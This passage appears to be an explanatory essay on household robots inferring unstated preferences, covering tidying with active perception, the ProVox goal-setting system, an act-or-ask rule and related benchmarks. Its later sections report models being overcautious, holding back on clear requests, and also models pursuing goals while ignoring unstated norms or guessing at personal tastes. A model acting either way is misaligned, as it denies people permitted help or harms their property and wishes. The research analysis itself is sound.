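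In a hypothetical run of 1,000 tasks, a robot with a 95% success rate fails 50 times. If an attentive user catches 45 of those failures, five get through. A robot with a 99% success rate fails only ten times, but if its user has relaxed and catches half of them, five still get through. Complacency weakens the case for relying on a person at 95%, and also for spending heavily to reach 99% if safety still depends on someone watching.

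Karamcheti argues that robots should ask for help when they need it, so that people wouldn't have to watch them constantly. Vocal Sandbox does this when a request contains a word outside its vocabulary. But its vision network always selects the highest-scoring pixel, and Grannen and colleagues describe no minimum score below which the robot would ask the user. The system therefore presents a wrong guess about the Play-Doh in the same way as a correct one, and the user has to notice the error on the screen.

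Karamcheti also told Georgia Tech that he wants robots to "start doing more and learning more when I leave the room". That is hard to combine with safeguards that need someone present to say "OK" or press a button. A person could review new skills after coming back, which would be quick if the robot had stored them as short functions like `pack`. If the robot had learned by changing the weights of a network, the person would have to test it to find out what had changed.

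## How a robot fills in what it was not told

A request to tidy a desk may contain no unfamiliar word, object or movement, so Vocal Sandbox would have nothing to ask about. But the request leaves most of the job unspecified. If a carefully built LEGO sports car is on the desk, the robot has to decide whether to leave it alone or take it apart and put the bricks away. Karamcheti co-wrote two papers on this problem. In the earlier one, the robot looks more closely and applies common sense. In the later one, it proposes each next step based on a goal the user wrote down beforehand.

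### Looking before acting

In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) ask how a robot should behave when nobody has told it what a particular owner wants. They combine ordinary ideas about tidying from a language model, GPT-4, with active perception, which means moving the camera to get information missing from the current view. For example, if a bag hides half of a LEGO car, even a perfect vision model can't tell from that picture what the car is made of.

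The system works in a loop:

1. It starts with a list of the objects on the surface. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the correct names.
2. The language model reasons about how to tidy each object and then asks a yes-or-no question about it. An apple belongs in the trash if someone has bitten into it but not if it is whole, so the model asks whether the apple is partially eaten.
3. The language model chooses one of five camera angles: front, back, left, right or top. To see whether an opaque mug is empty, it chooses the top.
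4. The robot takes the close-up, and a vision-language model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown".
5. The system records the answers and returns to step 2. The experiments used five rounds.
6. The language model picks the most appropriate action for each object from a list.

With this method, the robot left the LEGO car intact, threw away a browning, half-eaten banana and kept an unopened can of yerba mate on the desk, without needing a person to approve these choices first.

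### The MessySurfaces test

Kwon and colleagues asked 51 people to photograph cluttered surfaces, most of them office desks. Their dataset, MessySurfaces, covers 70 surfaces and 308 objects. Each object has five close-ups, which simulate the views a robot would get by moving its camera.

For every object, a language model wrote five possible states and an action to match each. A clean, empty cup should stay where it is, for example, while a full one should go on a coaster and a chipped one in the trash. Five annotators looked at the photographs and chose the best option, and the majority choice became the correct answer.

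The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions. One asked no questions, and another asked questions but answered them from the photograph of the whole surface. The third asked plain factual questions, such as what colour a cup is, rather than questions relevant to tidying.

| Full system compared with | Gain on MessySurfaces | Significant? | Gain in the robot test |
|---|---|---|---|
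| No questions | 27.7% | Yes | 13.5% |
| No close-ups | 6% | No | 18% |
| Factual questions only | 5% | No | 13.5% |

The paper's headline figures, 12.9% for MessySurfaces and 15% for the robot, are the averages of these gains, so most of the 12.9% comes from the comparison with a system that asked nothing and knew only the objects' names. The test does not show that close-ups lead to better decisions.

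There is better evidence that close-ups contain useful information. People could answer 35.5% more of the questions from the angle the language model chose than from the photograph of the whole surface, a significant difference. Always using the front view did almost as well, at 31%.

The vision-language model, InstructBLIP, was only slightly more accurate with the better pictures. It answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the photograph of the whole surface and 56.3% from the chosen close-up, although it had only three answers to choose from. The full system did better when people answered the questions instead of InstructBLIP.

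The robot test used 11 objects on two surfaces, arranged by the researchers so that the right action for each object was unambiguous. They entered the objects' positions by hand and programmed the camera angles and grasps for each object. Each object accounts for about nine percentage points, so the gains of 13.5% and 18% amount to between one and two objects. The test shows that the loop can direct a real arm, but not that the robot could find or handle objects nobody had prepared it for.

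*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, a mobile robot that checks facts such as "the cup is on the table" before and after each action. The robot queries a vision-language model about each fact in five different wordings. If the answers conflict or the model judges the view inadequate, the model suggests a direction such as "left" or "closer", and the robot moves that way to look again.

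In 100 trials of household tasks, this robot succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which lacks active perception. The two also differ in how they plan, so active perception may not explain the whole gap. Most of the newer robot's failures came from handling objects rather than seeing them.

### When looking is not enough

Kwon and colleagues also had people answer the MessySurfaces questions with all the photographs available. To their surprise, even these answers often differed from the majority choice, probably because some of the questions have no single right answer. The annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time on average. For example, they disagreed about whether to clean a slightly dusty keyboard.

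The researchers took nine questions on which a person and the system had chosen the same wrong answer. A participant judged that eight of the errors could be due to a missing preference and suggested what each preference might be. The researchers used one of these eight questions to adjust their prompt, then added the preferences and tested the system on the other seven. Accuracy rose by 86%, which corresponds to six of the seven correct.

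This is weak evidence about personal preferences. The participant was explaining why the annotators might have disagreed with the system, not describing a real owner's wishes. The suggested preferences also conflict, since the one for a game controller allows some dust while the one for a keyboard allows no dirt. The result mainly shows that GPT-4 could usually follow a preference once someone had stated it.

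A close-up photograph can show whether a keyboard is dusty, but not whether its owner minds. To learn that, the robot needs to ask the owner or remember something the owner said earlier. The 2023 system could do neither, because its prompt allowed only questions that a photograph could answer. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should sometimes ask for the person's preference.

Asking about every object would defeat the purpose of having a robot tidy up. *MIGU* (2026), which deals with ambiguous instructions, offers a simple rule for choosing between acting and asking. The robot gives each possible interpretation *h* a probability *b*(*h*). If *h*\* is the most likely interpretation and *R* is the reward for success, the value of acting immediately is:

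*V*_exec = *b*(*h*\*) · *R*

The robot then calculates *V*_query, the expected value of first asking its most useful yes-or-no question. It asks only if *V*_query is greater than *V*_exec.

Suppose a robot is 70% sure that the owner wants the dusty keyboard left alone, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. Acting on that guess is worth 0.7 on average. If the owner's answer would settle the matter, asking is worth 1 minus a penalty for the interruption, so the robot should ask only if that penalty is less than 0.3.

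In this formula a wrong action scores zero, which is too lenient for a robot that can break things. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the LEGO car is a toy to be put away, but taking apart someone's finished model scores −20. The expected score for acting is now 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the robot should ask even though it is almost certain. A robot that follows this reasoning would ask only when the answer depends on the owner and a mistake would be hard to undo.

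### How current models do on similar tests

Vision-language models have improved greatly since InstructBLIP, but for some time they still had difficulty judging what is appropriate. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) showed models first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action and the reason for it. The best model of the time got both right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about social norms and under 25% to perception.

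More recent tests examine whether a model follows unstated norms while pursuing another goal. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach its goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, such as using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials on average but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%.

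Compliance rose when the prompt mentioned a broad category such as traffic rules, and rose further when it stated the exact rule. The models could often follow a norm but did not apply it without a reminder. Describing the relevant objects also helped Gemini 3 Pro more than listing general norms. Kwon and colleagues had addressed this weakness by making the language model consider each object before choosing an action.

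The gap remains in later models. In *NormGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of the tasks, but only 51–55% while also respecting the norms that applied, compared with 88% for people. Telling models to be more careful may not be enough, because *RobotEQ* (2026) found some behaviour too aggressive and some too cautious.

Models also tend to guess when they should ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave them instructions that a robot should carry out only after getting more information, or not at all. Some depended on personal tastes the robot didn't know, such as "Hand me my favorite drink." GPT-5.4 held back in 16.9% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.6% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, in 60.3%. When GPT-5.4 went ahead, it sometimes treated "favorite" or "ugliest" as something it could see in the picture.

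Adding an explanation of when to hold back, with examples, to the prompt raised the rate at which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 held back from 18.2% to 93.6% across all types of instruction. However, holding back was the right response to every instruction in the test, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The improved prompt might also make a robot ask about clear requests.

### ProVox: stating the goal beforehand

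A user can tell the robot what they want before the work starts instead of leaving it to guess. *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) added this option to Vocal Sandbox and also let the robot propose actions. The changes were meant to fix two shortcomings of the original system: its designers had written one prompt for all users, and the robot stood idle after each command until the user gave another.

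Before the robot moves, a ProVox user types a goal on a screen, such as packing the children's lunches with Skittles and Rice Krispies treats, and then tries requests to see what plans the language model planner produces. If a plan is wrong, the user can define a new command by naming it, describing it and choosing its steps from a drop-down menu. In Vocal Sandbox, the language model generates the name and description. The ProVox screen also lets users review, edit and delete what they have taught.

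The procedure can capture how much someone trusts the robot as well as what they want in the bag. Grannen and colleagues describe one user who defines a single command for packing an object, and a warier user who splits the job into two commands. The first moves the arm above the object and the second moves the object to the bag, so the user can check that the robot has chosen the right object before it picks anything up.

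After each completed step, the system prompts the planner to propose another action towards the user's goal, giving it the session history and the current list of commands. The planner might suggest packing the Skittles next, or filling the whole next lunch bag. The robot speaks the proposal, shows it on the screen and waits for the user to approve it or give a different instruction.

The planner works from text and does not receive the camera image. If the Skittles slip out of the gripper on the way to the bag, the history may still list them as packed, and the planner will probably propose moving on to something else. The user has to notice the mistake.

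### Does the set-up help the robot make useful proposals?

Grannen and colleagues first tested the set-up procedure with 26 people who did not work beside a robot. They watched a 26-second video of a robot bagging lotion, a pen and candy. They then had 20 minutes to write a goal and define commands that would let the planner reproduce what the robot did.

The researchers counted how many of the planner's proposed actions matched those in the video. They also replaced the participant's goal, commands or both with neutral defaults.

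| What the planner received from the participant | Helpful actions proposed, on average |
|---|---|
| Goal and commands | 8.96 |
| Goal only | 3.88 |
| Commands only | 2.76 |
| Neither | 0.44 |

The full version did significantly better than the others. Combining the goal and the commands also helped more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because the planner needs information about both which items to pack and how to pack them.

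All the participants described the same video, so the test measured how well they could communicate a given task, not how well the system learned their own preferences. They still described it in very different ways, defining 39 different commands under 33 names. Five people named a command "pack", and they gave it three different sequences of steps between them. A single definition of "pack", written in advance by a designer, would have contradicted some of theirs.

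### How much time does ProVox save?

In the second study, nine people aged 25 to 28 packed three lunch bags with ProVox and three with Vocal Sandbox, in random order. They made the sandwiches while the robot packed the snacks and hand sanitizer. The job took an average of 11.63 minutes with ProVox, significantly less than the 18.98 minutes with Vocal Sandbox, a reduction of 38.7%.

Those times leave out the set-up, which took 5.58 minutes. Including it brings the ProVox total to 17.21 minutes and cuts the saving to about 9%. This is the fairer comparison for a single short job, because Vocal Sandbox users had to teach any new commands during the timed task. The remaining difference is less than two minutes, and with nine participants it could easily be due to chance.

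Grannen and colleagues point out that set-up takes a fixed amount of time, so longer jobs should benefit more. ProVox saved about two and a half minutes per bag, so it made up the set-up time during the third bag. If that rate held for six bags, the total time saving would be about 24%. The study can't show how much of that would come from the set-up and how much from the proposals, because it tested no version with only one of them.

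The abstract also reports "31.9% less user burden", but in the results this figure is the share of the time that participants went along with the robot's plans, which doesn't measure effort. It could mean that users accepted 31.9% of the robot's proposals, or that 31.9% of the robot's actions began as its own proposals. The second reading fits better, because Grannen and colleagues introduce the figure as a comparison of actions started by the user and by the robot. Participants also spent 19.0% less time giving instructions, which is a more direct measure of effort.

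Participants rated ProVox significantly higher for ease of use and helpfulness. The paper also reports a 22.5% gain in trustworthiness, but the difference was not statistically significant, as with trust in the gift-bag study.

### General norms and one person's wishes

The tidying robot acts on general norms without asking for approval, while ProVox acts on one person's stated goal and asks before each plan. General norms require no effort from the user and suit cases where nearly everyone would agree, such as throwing away a half-eaten banana. They don't reliably predict whether a particular owner minds dust. A stated goal can settle that only if the user thought to mention dust. When ProVox asks for approval, the user has another chance to notice what they left out.

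A stated preference is useful only if the planner follows it when it conflicts with the usual choice. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this with ten small vision-language models used in robotics. The researchers showed each model a household scene, such as a wet hallway floor with a woman crying nearby, and told it which value to put first. When that value differed from the model's default, the model chose a suitable action only 13–25% of the time, while random guessing would score about 20%. Training one of the models on such cases raised its score from 18% to 78%, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

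The newest large models are better at remembering what a person likes. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as household robots over simulated weeks. If a resident mentioned a favourite drink on Tuesday, for example, the robot was expected to remember it on Thursday. The models generally remembered such preferences well. They did worst when several residents made competing requests.

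ProVox avoids such conflicts by taking its goal from a single user. But in a shared home, the person who asks for a tidy desk may not be the one who built the LEGO car.
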